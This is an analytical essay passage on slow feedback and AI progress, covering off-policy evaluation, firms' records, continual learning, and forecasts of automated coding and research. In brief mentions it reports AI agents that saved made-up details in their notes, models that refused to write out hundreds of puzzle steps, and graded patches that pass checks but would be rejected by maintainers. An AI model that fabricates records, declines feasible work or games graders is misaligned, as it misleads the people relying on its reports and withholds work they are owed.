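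*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that under mild conditions the variance of the basic estimate grows exponentially with the number of decisions. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of records needed can double with each extra decision, even for a version of the method designed to be more stable. In a version of the simulated visiting programme, Rawat calculated that the variance of the weights rises from 2.8 over 4 decisions to 5.8 billion over 64. The problem can also be hard to notice. When he estimated the variance from 100,000 simulated histories, the estimate fell as the number of decisions rose from 32 to 64, because the histories with enormous weights were too rare to turn up.

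*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proposes comparing how often each policy leads to a given situation instead of matching whole histories. Data from a firm with $50,000 in cash and 300 customers could then help evaluate the new policy, however the firm reached that position. Liu and colleagues found that under some conditions the variance of the estimate then grows roughly with the square of the number of decisions instead of exponentially, though they also constructed two-step problems in which the method makes the estimate worse. The method requires a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to the future. This is plausible for a warehouse's stock but harder for a company, because two companies with the same cash and number of customers may have very different products and staff.

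### Where firms already learn from their records

Reinforcement learning works inside some firms, mostly for decisions that they make very often and record in detail. One example in Rawat's survey is Meta's system for bidding on advertising space on behalf of advertisers. Meta didn't let half-trained policies bid, because even slightly bad ones could lose millions of dollars within hours. Instead, it randomly varied its existing bids by around 5% on a fraction of its traffic for two weeks, which lowered performance by about half a percent. This produced about 1.2 billion recorded steps from some 200,000 advertising campaigns. Training on these records adjusted a couple of dozen numbers in the existing bidding formula. In two live tests, each covering about 50 billion displayed advertisements, Meta's performance measure rose by 0.17% and 0.16%.

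The ride-hailing company DiDi matches passengers to drivers every two seconds. A conventional program still does the matching, but it now uses a learned estimate of how much a driver in each place can expect to earn by the end of the day, so it can avoid sending drivers to places with few later passengers. DiDi alternated between this system and the old one every three hours for two weeks in five cities. Drivers' income rose by 1.3% on average, although it fell by 0.7% in one city. Unlike Meta's system, DiDi's keeps learning while it runs, which is possible because the result of each trip is known within an hour or so.

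Each system controls one narrow part of a business that people had already made work. Rawat found that nearly all confirmed deployments are at a few very large technology companies and typically bring gains of around one or two percent. He warns about other uses: "Rare, one-shot, or low-volume decisions leave nothing to learn from."

A firm may decide to enter a new country only five times in a decade, whereas Meta recorded about a billion steps. Meta also knew the probability of each recorded bid because it had added the randomness itself. Boards don't choose countries at random, so nobody can say how likely a board was to decide as it did. Off-policy evaluation divides by that probability to weight each recorded decision, so its weights would be unreliable here.

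A developer could get more cases by pooling many firms' records. If 10,000 firms have each entered five countries, that makes 50,000 cases, covering very different strategies. Another simulation by Rawat suggests that this variety is valuable. He used 500 recorded sequences of sales to rank six discount policies. The best policy was never to discount, because customers in the simulation come to expect the discounts they have seen. When the records came from random discounts, a fitted model ranked the policies no better than chance, since customers in those records had nearly always come to expect a discount. When the records came from seven different past policies, the correlation between the six policies' estimated and true values rose to 0.70. Real firms have followed far more than seven strategies, but the simulation had complete records of every sequence, whatever its result.

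### Failed firms and missing reasons

Company records are seldom that complete. A firm that lasts twenty years leaves twenty years of accounts, while one that fails after eighteen months may leave little more than a bankruptcy filing. Suppose 1,000 firms expand quickly and 1,000 expand slowly. 20% of the fast firms survive and are worth $10 million each, while 60% of the slow firms survive and are worth $4 million each. Expanding slowly is better on average, at $2.4 million per firm compared with $2 million. But if only the survivors' records remain, expanding quickly looks two and a half times as good, and an AI trained on those records would learn to expand quickly.

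A developer who knows what share of failed firms left usable records can partly correct for the missing ones. If one in ten did, she can count each of those firms ten times. This assumes that failed firms with records resemble those without, which is doubtful because a firm that closed in an orderly way is more likely to have kept its files. Investors who funded both successes and failures may have better data, but only on the kinds of firm they chose.

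The records of surviving firms have gaps too. The accounts show that a firm kept its price at $200, but not that its largest customer had phoned and threatened to leave. An AI that reads only the accounts may conclude that the manager was timid. Missing reasons also make reweighting unreliable, because the threat affected both the decision and what would probably have happened if the firm had raised its price. Emails and meeting notes can supply some of the reasons, but people often write down the ones that sound best, or write them after they know the result. Firms that record their staff at work to teach AI their jobs could capture more of the real reasons, but only for decisions made from now on, and the results of strategic decisions will still take years.

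## Transferring skills and learning on the job

The strongest objection to the startup argument is that people learn to run companies even though their results arrive as late as an AI's would, so slow results can't make learning impossible. A first-time chief executive has never run a company before, and nobody learns the job by running thousands of companies or reading the files of thousands that failed.

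Suppose a chief executive spent fifteen years in sales before taking over a small software firm. She has negotiated hundreds of contracts, most of which she won or lost within weeks. She has watched two employers hire badly, and she can phone a board member who has been through a recession. Once in the job, she hears a customer complain on Monday and changes the delivery schedule on Tuesday. To learn the same way, an AI would need transfer, the ability to use what it learned on one kind of task to do better on another. It would also need sample efficiency, the ability to reach a given level of skill with little experience, and a memory that lasts as long as the job does.

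People also do the whole job without outside help. *Foom & Doom 1* points out that if people were like current AIs, they could do only narrow parts of founding and running a company, and would need some other intelligent being to help with the rest. People had to step in repeatedly during the live trials, which fits this description.

But people aren't reliably good at running companies. In Lerner's founder data, about four in five first-time founders didn't meet the study's demanding standard of success, and those who had already run a failed company did hardly better. That supports the view that founders get most of their skill from something other than running companies, but it also means that most people who learn this way fall short of that standard. An AI that learned as people do might become an ordinary executive after a few companies, but becoming a much better one might still take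 more feedback than people get.

Transfer is also easy to confuse with sample efficiency. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which needed many orders of magnitude more data. Much of the teenager's speed comes from transfer, because she has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move and how people behave.

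A language model's training data contains more about business than any executive has read, but most of that text describes decisions without recording how anyone made them. Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He thinks code is the obvious exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

### From mathematics to open-ended work

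If practice on checkable tasks made models better at everything, developers could avoid slow feedback by training on more mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested how far such gains carry over, using small models such as Qwen3-8B. It varied the prompts, from mathematics problems to open-ended chat, separately from the reward, which came from either a verifier or a reward model.

Scores in mathematics and code improved by similar amounts with every combination of prompts and reward source. Even training on chat with a reward model raised them almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. Gains on open-ended work depended much more on the combination. They levelled off with a verifier whatever the prompts were, but with a reward model they grew as the prompts became more open-ended.

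Training on more mathematics is therefore a poor substitute for using a judge of open-ended work, even though such judges have weaknesses. Part of the reward models' advantage may not be real, because the researchers also used model judges to measure open-ended quality, and those judges may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward models. The pattern held with different judges, which makes this less likely. But the researchers didn't test long tasks that take an agent many steps, so their results are only indirect evidence about running a company.

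The strongest models are also uneven. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated wholesale business, Astra did better than the other models but earned 28% less than the scripted strategy. Some ability may have carried over from mathematics, although OpenAI may also have trained Astra on business tasks.

Skill doesn't always carry over from the checkable part of a job to the rest of it. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench patches that automatic graders accept. Transfer from short to long versions of the same task seems to work better, as Kim and colleagues found with puzzles and web navigation, but running a company isn't a longer version of a task developers can already check.

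### Building skills in one at a time

Developers' own behaviour suggests that transfer is weak. According to Reed, Mechanize describes each of its training environments as a week's work by one engineer to fix a single failure that somebody observed in a leading model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, based a broader argument on this practice:

1. Developers pay for environments that teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel.
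2. People don't rehearse every program they might ever need, because they can learn a new one when a job requires it.
3. If models will soon learn on the job too, this spending on separate skills is pointless.
4. If they won't, AI that can do nearly all office work is not close.

Patel concludes that developers expect their models to remain poor at learning on the job. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to expert systems, an older kind of AI in which programmers coded specialists' knowledge by hand. Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for a large part of what people call algorithmic progress. If he is right, recent progress is weaker evidence that researchers are close to an algorithm that can learn from little data.

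Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work includes looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. The AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that another laboratory may prepare its slides differently, and that it isn't worth building a training programme for every such task. A chief executive's job is full of such tasks. For example, she learns that one customer threatens to leave every spring but never does, and that the head of engineering says "two weeks" when he means six.

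Patel accepts that teaching a common skill once makes more sense than having every copy of a model learn it at work. This concession weakens his third step. A developer who expected models to learn on the job by 2028 would still pay for Excel training in 2026 if it brought in customers sooner. The spending is good evidence of what developers expect to sell in the next year or two, but weak evidence of what they expect after that.

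Training skills one at a time might also achieve a lot. If each engineer fixed one failure a week, 1,000 engineers would fix about 50,000 a year. That could cover most widely used software, but the engineers wouldn't learn things specific to one firm, such as which of its customers is bluffing.

### Memory that lasts through the job

Continual learning is learning that goes on while a model is in use. Patel expected developers to release early versions in 2026, but thought reaching human level could take another 5 to 10 years. He compared it with learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 could do in 2020 and developers are still improving. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel about the problem, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic.

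*Prosaic Continual Learning* describes two current problems with updating a model's weights while it works. Either the model usually forgets other things it knew, or the updates have to be very small because there is so little useful data. The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and give the model detailed documentation and summaries of its earlier work, along with a context window large enough to hold them.

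Notes have had mixed results for AI agents in business. Claudius's shop did better after several changes, including the addition of customer records. But HurumoAI's agents also saved details they had made up, and models in Bansal and colleagues' simulator often failed to act on their own correct notes. A written lesson doesn't change the model's habits, so the model has to apply it each time.

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to an earlier version of Patel's argument. He expected developers to start with a crude solution, retraining the model every week and eventually every day on new data, with a growing share from its work in real jobs, and to find more elegant methods later. He gave flexible learning on the job a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, whereas Patel's date was 2032. The dates differed mostly because Kokotajlo expected AI to be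 speeding up AI research by then.

Frequent retraining would help a lot with some lessons and very little with others. If a result arrives D days after a decision and the developer retrains the model every U days, the model can use the lesson after at most

$$L=D+U$$

days, leaving out the time that training itself takes. Suppose a customer complains three days after a late delivery. With retraining every six months, the model may take up to 186 days to learn from the complaint. Weekly retraining reduces that to 10 days. For a strategy whose result takes three years, the same change reduces the wait from 1,278 days to 1,102, or by 14%.

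Retraining could also give an AI an advantage over human executives. Patel describes Millidge's suggestion that many copies of a model could work in different firms and bring what they learn back to a shared model. A thousand copies, each in a different company, would gather about 19 years of experience every week. Patel expects diminishing returns, because the second thousand copies would mostly meet situations that the first thousand had already met. The returns should diminish more slowly for rare events, such as a supplier's bankruptcy, which an executive may see only once in her career.

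### A learning algorithm that needs less data

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, makes the most detailed case that inefficient learning is a temporary problem. It starts from the fact that today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to 1 million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. People can learn from so much less, so an algorithm with human sample efficiency is possible.

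Its next premise is that trained networks generalise poorly but learning algorithms transfer well. A network that AlphaZero trained on chess can't play Go, but the same algorithm can learn both games. Researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind most language models, for text, but it also works for images, audio and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, yet people use it to learn string theory. An efficient learning algorithm found by working on digital tasks would therefore probably work on real jobs too.

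Human learning is the only one of the three examples that needed little data in new fields, so the premise rests heavily on a single case. AlphaZero needed millions of games of chess and had to train separately for Go, and transformers usually need a great deal of data in each new field. These two examples show that an algorithm can work in a new field when there is plenty of data or feedback.

Forethought then argues that AI systems able to automate AI research could find such an algorithm. They might make training more sample-efficient, improve models' ability to learn from information in their context without retraining, turn a small amount of real data into a large amount of practice material, or find a completely new approach. Forethought is unsure whether more efficient training would reach human efficiency, since it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved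 so far, but it expects some combination of these approaches to work.

Developers could also test for transfer as they go, whereas evolution never tested whether human brains could learn string theory. They might design an algorithm on mathematics and programming, then see how quickly it learns the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. They would keep the versions that learn all of them quickly and try those on a few real jobs.

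Reed doubts that this would be enough, because AI researchers can't tell which of two learning algorithms is better without a varied set of real problems to test them on. He also argues that sample efficiency is useless where there is no data. For example, customers' reactions to a new product don't exist until somebody sells it to them. He spends weeks planning his strategy for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, but the plan is usually worthless within minutes of meeting the other players.

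Reed's second point is strong against an AI that learns everything before it is deployed, but weaker against one that keeps learning afterwards. If that AI learned efficiently, it could sell the product to 50 customers and adjust. His first point is most serious for slow tasks. Developers can find out in a week how fast an algorithm learns accounting software, and they can test it on simulated companies whose rules they know. But they would need years to find out whether it draws the right lessons from a real company's strategy.

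### Recording people at work

Even an efficient learner needs some experience of each job. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras on their heads. Four months of this would give

$$1{,}000\times\frac{4}{12}\approx 333\ \text{years}$$

of experience, which Forethought rounds to 300. For many jobs that looks like plenty. A bookkeeper closes the accounts every month, so the recordings would contain 4,000 complete monthly closings, including the mistakes and how people found them. For skills specific to one role, Forethought expects the AI to learn more slowly, by shadowing the person who does it.

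Current training methods probably couldn't make much use of these recordings, which Transformer considers too unstructured. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the work, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and the first attempt would fail. Forethought's estimate assumes that the efficient algorithm already exists and can learn from messy data as people do.

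The recordings also belong to firms that may not want to share them. Forethought considers this a more serious obstacle than the time needed to collect the data. A firm's private knowledge often protects it from competitors, and an AI company that learned that knowledge could sell it to all those competitors. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

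Forethought gives two reasons to expect that firms would eventually share their data. First, once AI could do far more with the data, an AI company could pay a firm more than the firm's expected future profits and still gain. Second, the AI company could train a separate model that only that firm may use. Firms that refused would also face pressure from competitors that had automated. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a rapid acceleration in AI software.

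Its own example shows how the first kind of deal can fail. Three companies that supply a sandwich industry with bread, butter and cheese each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their knowledge to an AI company, the industry's profit rises from $3 to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the third company controls the scarce ingredient and takes $4. The other two share the remaining $1, less than the $2 they earned before. An equal split of the $9 gives each company $3, so each would rather be the only one that doesn't sell and earn $4. Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is.

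An exclusive deal avoids that problem but also prevents the pooling that produced the 300 years of experience. A firm with 1,000 bookkeepers could still provide plenty of recordings for its own model, but it has only one chief executive, and recording her for four months would give only four months of experience.

### A thousand executives on camera

Neither Forethought nor its critics work through the estimate for chief executives, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose 1,000 of them agree to pool their recordings. Each company follows one strategy for three years and then starts another, and the starting dates are spread evenly. If recording lasts T months and a strategy lasts D months, the expected number of strategies on record from start to finish is

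$$1{,}000\times\frac{T-D}{D}$$

when T is at least D, and zero otherwise. Four months of recording would therefore contain no complete strategy, despite adding up to 333 years. About 111 strategies would end during those months, but the cameras would have missed at least the first 32 months of each. To record 111 from start to finish, the developer would have to keep the cameras running for 40 months.

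The recordings would still be valuable for showing how executives read accounts, negotiate and handle a resignation, and many of these actions have results within weeks. But the AI would have to decide which of the 1,000 executives to imitate when they disagree about strategy. Their companies' past profits are a poor guide, because researchers disagree about how much of a company's profit is due to its chief executive.

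The best answer is that human executives never had such recordings either. If each of the 1,000 executives has worked for 30 years at firms that change strategy every three years, each has seen about ten strategies through to the end, usually from a more junior job. Interviewing them all would give up to 10,000 accounts of strategies with known outcomes. Firms' files could add some details, though they leave out many failures and many of the real reasons for decisions. With these accounts, the files and four months of recordings, a learner as efficient as a person would have more to learn from than any new chief executive has.

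This answer makes it plausible that an AI could match human executives without waiting three years for new results, if somebody finds the efficient algorithm. The case that it could outperform them this way is much weaker. The 10,000 accounts would be told with hindsight by people who had risen to the top. They would contain the executives' shared mistakes, which the AI would probably learn too. To discover those mistakes, it would need results from companies that did what these executives advise against.

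## Does slow feedback hold back AI progress as a whole?

An AI could improve quickly at tasks that give faster feedback even if it has to wait years to discover where experienced executives are wrong. Arguments about slow feedback often conflate three claims: that AI will be slow to master running companies, that slow feedback will hold back AI research, and that it will delay AI's effects on the economy.

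Faster AI research, large economic change and AI that runs companies well could each happen without the others. AI research could speed up tenfold while AI systems remained mediocre chief executives, because a laboratory can test a training algorithm without founding a startup. The economy could change a great deal under human chief executives if AI did the bookkeeping, programming and customer service. And an AI that ran companies very well might have little effect for years if owners and lenders refused to let it. The losses at Anthropic's office shop are therefore weak evidence about the speed of AI research, and a record score in mathematics is weak evidence about the economy.

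### A forecast that counts feedback as one gap

The startup argument began as a reply to Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had outlined a method he called "benchmarks and gaps". Forecasters using this method start with a test that AI will soon master, list the differences between the test and the real job, and estimate how long AI will take to overcome each one. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) applied the method to a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply.

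Their starting point was RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks on which human experts had spent up to eight hours each. A program scores the work, and an agent can ask for its score at any time. Lifland and Jurkovic then estimated the remaining gaps in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made separate estimates. These are the medians:

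| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people longer | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests, and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

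Weak feedback accounts for about a seventh of the sum of Lifland's medians. It accounts for a quarter of FutureSearch's total, where it is the largest gap.

Lifland's six-month estimate is rough. He guessed that removing repeated tries and intermediate scores would delay progress by 1 to 18 months, and that this would close only 5–50% of the gap to work that is very hard to evaluate. But he also expected an AI that could handle huge coding projects to have closed most of that gap already. This gave him a range of 0.8 to 45 months, whose geometric mean is six months. Jurkovic first estimated 12–24 months, then halved this to allow for the progress such an AI would already have made. His median is only three months because he set the bottom of his range very low, in case skill at checkable tasks generalises well.

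FutureSearch's forecasters had good reason to worry about this gap. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked theirs 3.4 times. Because the agents rely more on trying something and checking the score, working without one could hurt their performance more than the experts'.

Even the longest of these estimates is about programming without tests. A programmer given a vague request can usually find out within days or weeks whether the result is what people wanted. The forecast is about feedback that is hard to get, which is a different problem from feedback that arrives three years later.

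In the forum discussion where Lifland outlined the method, another participant argued that it would make forecasts too optimistic. Developers work hardest on what they can measure, and anything they can measure well becomes a benchmark, so the gaps are whatever they can't measure. Benchmarks improve quickly partly because they give researchers fast, precise feedback, so we should expect slower progress on the gaps. The participant found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, was better than them at programming contests but couldn't do their job for even an hour without constant help. It was bad at working out which parts of a messy situation mattered.

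The reply is probably right about the direction of the error, but it doesn't show how large the error is. Jurkovic made a rough attempt to measure something similar by comparing results on the tasks METR classed as tidy and "messy". The best success rate on messy tasks was behind the rate on tidy ones by about 15 months for tasks that took people less than an hour, and by about 7 months for longer tasks. If the real gap were that small, it would hardly matter to a ten-year forecast. But METR could score its messy tasks, so the comparison leaves out the work that worried the participant.

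Later forecasts no longer treated feedback as a separate gap. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which Lifland and Kokotajlo helped build, extends METR's trend in task length to predict when AI will automate coding. It then models how quickly AI's research judgement improves. It assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, which Lifland doubted. He moved his median for when AI will automate coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of data. Slow feedback would be only part of that adjustment.

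In August 2026 the AI Futures Project started to rely more on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies. This seems to account for weak feedback better, because those programmers often get vague requests without tests, and an AI that can't handle such requests won't speed up their work much. But coding uplift leaves out decisions outside programming, and Lifland still expects data shortages to make progress somewhat slower than the forecasting model predicts.

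### What a closed laboratory could learn

Reed's essay takes its name from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He accepts that AI systems are beginning to build their successors. But he argues that in a laboratory cut off from the economy, they would have only benchmarks to aim at, so their scores would rise much faster than their ability to do the work the benchmarks represent.

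Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to its current level at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks developers now face the same lack of data for most other jobs, because nobody has recorded the work itself. For example, he doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine's army most. To get such data, developers would have to put AI to work throughout the economy, or take over whole lines of business themselves.

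If Reed is right, AI will be slow to master company leadership and many other jobs, and its economic effects will come more slowly too. His argument gives much less reason to expect slow AI research, because laboratories do have records of that work, including code, experiments and results, and they produce more every day. Reed also says his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about the economy in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and the adoption of those applications, and argue that each has its own speed limits. A better method has little economic effect until somebody turns it into a reliable product and organisations change how they work. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

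Self-driving cars are the best precedent for those who argue that slow feedback holds back AI progress as a whole. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and Waymo, which grew out of it, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Developers had to introduce the cars gradually because a mistake could kill somebody.

Driving differs from running a company, however, because most of its feedback is fast. A car that brakes too late hits something within seconds. Showing that serious accidents are rare enough takes a long time. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A developer then needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its cars are safer. This takes six years with 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year, but only about seven months with 10,000 cars. Running more companies at once,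 by contrast, doesn't make the results of a company's third year arrive any sooner. Self-driving cars are therefore good evidence that the need for reliability can delay a product by a decade, but much weaker evidence about how late results affect learning.

### How quickly research ideas prove themselves

AI research has much faster feedback than corporate strategy. A small training experiment can finish in hours or days, and the laboratory that runs it also owns the computers, code and model. Forethought points out that if an AI is bad at some research task, the laboratory can watch it fail on real work, write better tests and train it again. AI research could therefore plausibly accelerate before AI becomes good at running other businesses.

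Forethought still thinks missing data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. There is plenty of data on coding but much less on good research judgement, which includes choosing a direction, deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results.

Some of that judgement is quick to check. If an AI predicts that a change to the training algorithm will help a small model, an experiment can test this by the next day. It takes longer to find out whether the change also helps the largest models. Some methods work better with more computing power, and Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if developers kept the size of their training runs constant. Researchers can get some evidence from medium-sized runs, but the final check may be a full-sized run lasting months. A decision to spend three years on a new kind of AI is about as slow to judge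 as a company strategy.

In the discussion of Lifland's forecast, one participant objected that RE-Bench covers only straightforward engineering. If further progress depends on new concepts, AI could automate most research tasks and still leave the most important ones to people. Another replied that published research contains many promising ideas that nobody has followed up, so automated researchers could make progress by combining and testing them, even with a low success rate. That approach relies on fast feedback, and it would work best for ideas whose value can be seen in small experiments.

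Some early evidence suggests that AI's research judgement is improving. In the AI Futures Project's August update, the forecaster Brendan Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on verifiable tasks. A test needs answers that somebody can check now, so it can't show whether Opus 5 would choose a good research direction for the next three years.

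In the AI Futures Model, progress depends heavily on how quickly AI acquires this judgement. Suppose AI has fully automated AI research and only its research judgement continues to improve. With Lifland's median assumptions, each doubling of research speed then takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling instead takes less time than the last.

### When part of the work can't go faster

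Suppose a share s of the work behind a research advance can't be sped up, and the rest goes k times faster. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s+\frac{1-s}{k}}$$

If s is 20% and k is 10, the speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. A project that took 100 days, including 20 days waiting for a training run, would now take 28, and the wait would make up 71% of that time instead of 20%. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can never exceed five.

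In a rough estimate, Forethought instead assumes that AI increases the thinking that goes into research tenfold, and that thinking and computing contribute equally to software progress. Software progress would then speed up by a factor of the square root of 10, or about three. Since software is only part of AI progress, Forethought expects AI progress as a whole to go about twice as fast.

At this level the two formulas give similar answers for software, but they diverge as AI gets faster. If the amount of thinking rises a thousandfold, Forethought's formula gives a speed-up of about 32, whereas the formula with a fixed 20% still gives less than five. The difference depends on whether extra thinking can replace slow experiments. To some extent it can, because researchers with more time can design each experiment better and learn more from its results. Lifland also expects laboratories with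 a huge supply of AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments. Extra thinking seems much less able to replace a company's third year, which would show what customers and competitors do.

Forethought also argues that shortages of data would slow an acceleration in AI research without preventing it. For example, when AI invents a new method, there won't be millions of posts and tutorials explaining it, so AI may be worse at using its own inventions than at using today's methods. But this would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. If two steps that would have taken four months and one month each take 50% longer, they take six months and six weeks, and the second is still four times as fast as the first. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the total time.

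This reasoning works for a handicap that multiplies the length of each step, but slow feedback can also add a fixed wait to each step. Suppose each step takes a quarter as long as the one before, starting with four months. Ten steps take about 5.3 months, or 8 months with the 50% handicap. If each step instead includes an added two-month wait for a large training run, no step can take less than two months, and the ten steps take more than 25 months.

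Developers could shorten that wait by using smaller training runs, and Forethought thinks a very fast acceleration would probably require this. Recent forecasts give more weight to waiting. In August the AI Futures Project added the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms to its forecast, which made its predicted acceleration somewhat slower. Halstead also gave each simulation a 25% chance that the acceleration must take at least six months, to allow for other waits nobody has thought of. Slow feedback within AI research could therefore make an acceleration take years instead of months, even though the waits are far shorter than those involved in running a company.

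### Task length and waiting time

People often cite METR's measurements as evidence that longer tasks haven't slowed AI down. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks and tested AI models on the same ones. A model's horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The seven-month doubling time that Ord cited is the average for 2019 to 2025. The horizon doubled about every 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, according to Lifland and Jurkovic. METR's larger set of tasks, released in January 2026, gave a similar recent rate.

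This is good evidence that AI can learn to do long tasks, at least in software. But the test's tasks are now too short to measure the best models reliably. METR (2026) says in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its May estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. The measurements therefore can't show whether the trend continued, sped up or slowed over the rest of 2026.

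The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. Epoch AI compared it with results on OSWorld, a set of simple tasks such as using ordinary computer programs. People took a median of about 112 seconds on these tasks, but the best AI systems at the time completed only a little over 40% of them. Yet AI could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

More importantly, working time and waiting time are separate, and a time horizon measures only the first. If a task takes a person w hours and an AI works v times as fast, the time until the AI's training can use the result is roughly

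$$\frac{w}{v}+D$$

where D is the outcome delay. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that AI agents do METR's tasks about five times as fast as people. A programming project that takes a person 160 hours would then take an AI 32 hours, and if it comes with tests, D is a few minutes. Choosing a supplier might take a person four hours and an AI 48 minutes, but if the contract runs for a year, the full result arrives a year later in both cases. The supplier decision is 40 times shorter by METR's measure, and its feedback is about 270 times slower.

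So a rising time horizon is evidence of progress on w but almost no evidence about D. METR's tasks can be scored automatically or otherwise promptly, whereas tasks with three-year results could not be scored until those three years had passed. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) adds that all of its tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human projects involve working with others. METR is also unsure whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a whole job alone or only replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager. Only the first would be much use to someone who wants an AI chief executive.

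Longer tasks should still make training slower and more expensive, because w/v grows and each attempt uses more computing. It's surprising that this hasn't visibly slowed progress. Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, suggests three explanations:

1. Developers may be getting much more out of the same chips. Training software is complicated, and fixing one bad bug can save more than a clever idea. He cites a story that an early training run for GPT-4 added up many small numbers with too little precision, which can ruin the result.
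2. Progress may actually have slowed without anyone noticing. It is easy to spot the mistakes of a model that is less capable than you are, but hard to judge how far a better one has moved ahead.
3. Some gains may come from traits that are cheap to improve, such as persistence. In one well-known test, models failed a puzzle because they refused to write out hundreds of steps, although they could easily have written a program to do it.

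Goedecke offers these as possibilities and has no measurements to choose between them. The first and third would let developers cope with longer tasks for a while, but neither would help with a late result, since fixing a bug doesn't make customers renew their subscriptions sooner. Persistence might help an AI run a company, as it did in Bansal and colleagues' simulator, but an AI can also persist with a bad strategy for three years.

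### Measuring the effect on research and revenue

The best test of whether weak feedback is holding back AI research would be how much faster researchers work with AI. Estimates differ. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's staff estimated in an April 2026 survey that AI made them four times as fast at coding, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks its figure is too low, because people who expected AI to help a lot were less likely to take part.

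Kokotajlo's forecast shows how much this disagreement matters. He assumes that U − 1 doubles every d months, where U is the coding uplift. The time until it reaches a target U* is then

$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U_0-1}$$

where U₀ is today's value. He takes U₀ as 2, d as 5 months and U* as 20, the level at which he expects an AI company to prefer losing all its human programmers to losing AI. This gives about 21 months. Starting from the Anthropic survey's figure of 4, it takes about 13 months. Starting from 1.04, it takes about 44. Even the slowest of these would mean automated coding by about 2030, provided that the doubling continues.

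Staff surveys may also leave out the time spent repairing code later. If AI-written code needs more repairs than human-written code, early estimates of the speed-up will be too high. The AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the speed-up, but argues that this would exaggerate the speed-up's growth only if the bias had been increasing. Kokotajlo's starting value of 2 is half the survey's figure because he also takes lower estimates into account.

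These figures are also about coding, which has some of the fastest feedback in AI research. They are evidence against the claim that slow feedback will prevent any speedup in AI research. We can't infer from them how much slow feedback will limit the choice of research directions, and we can infer even less about corporate strategy.

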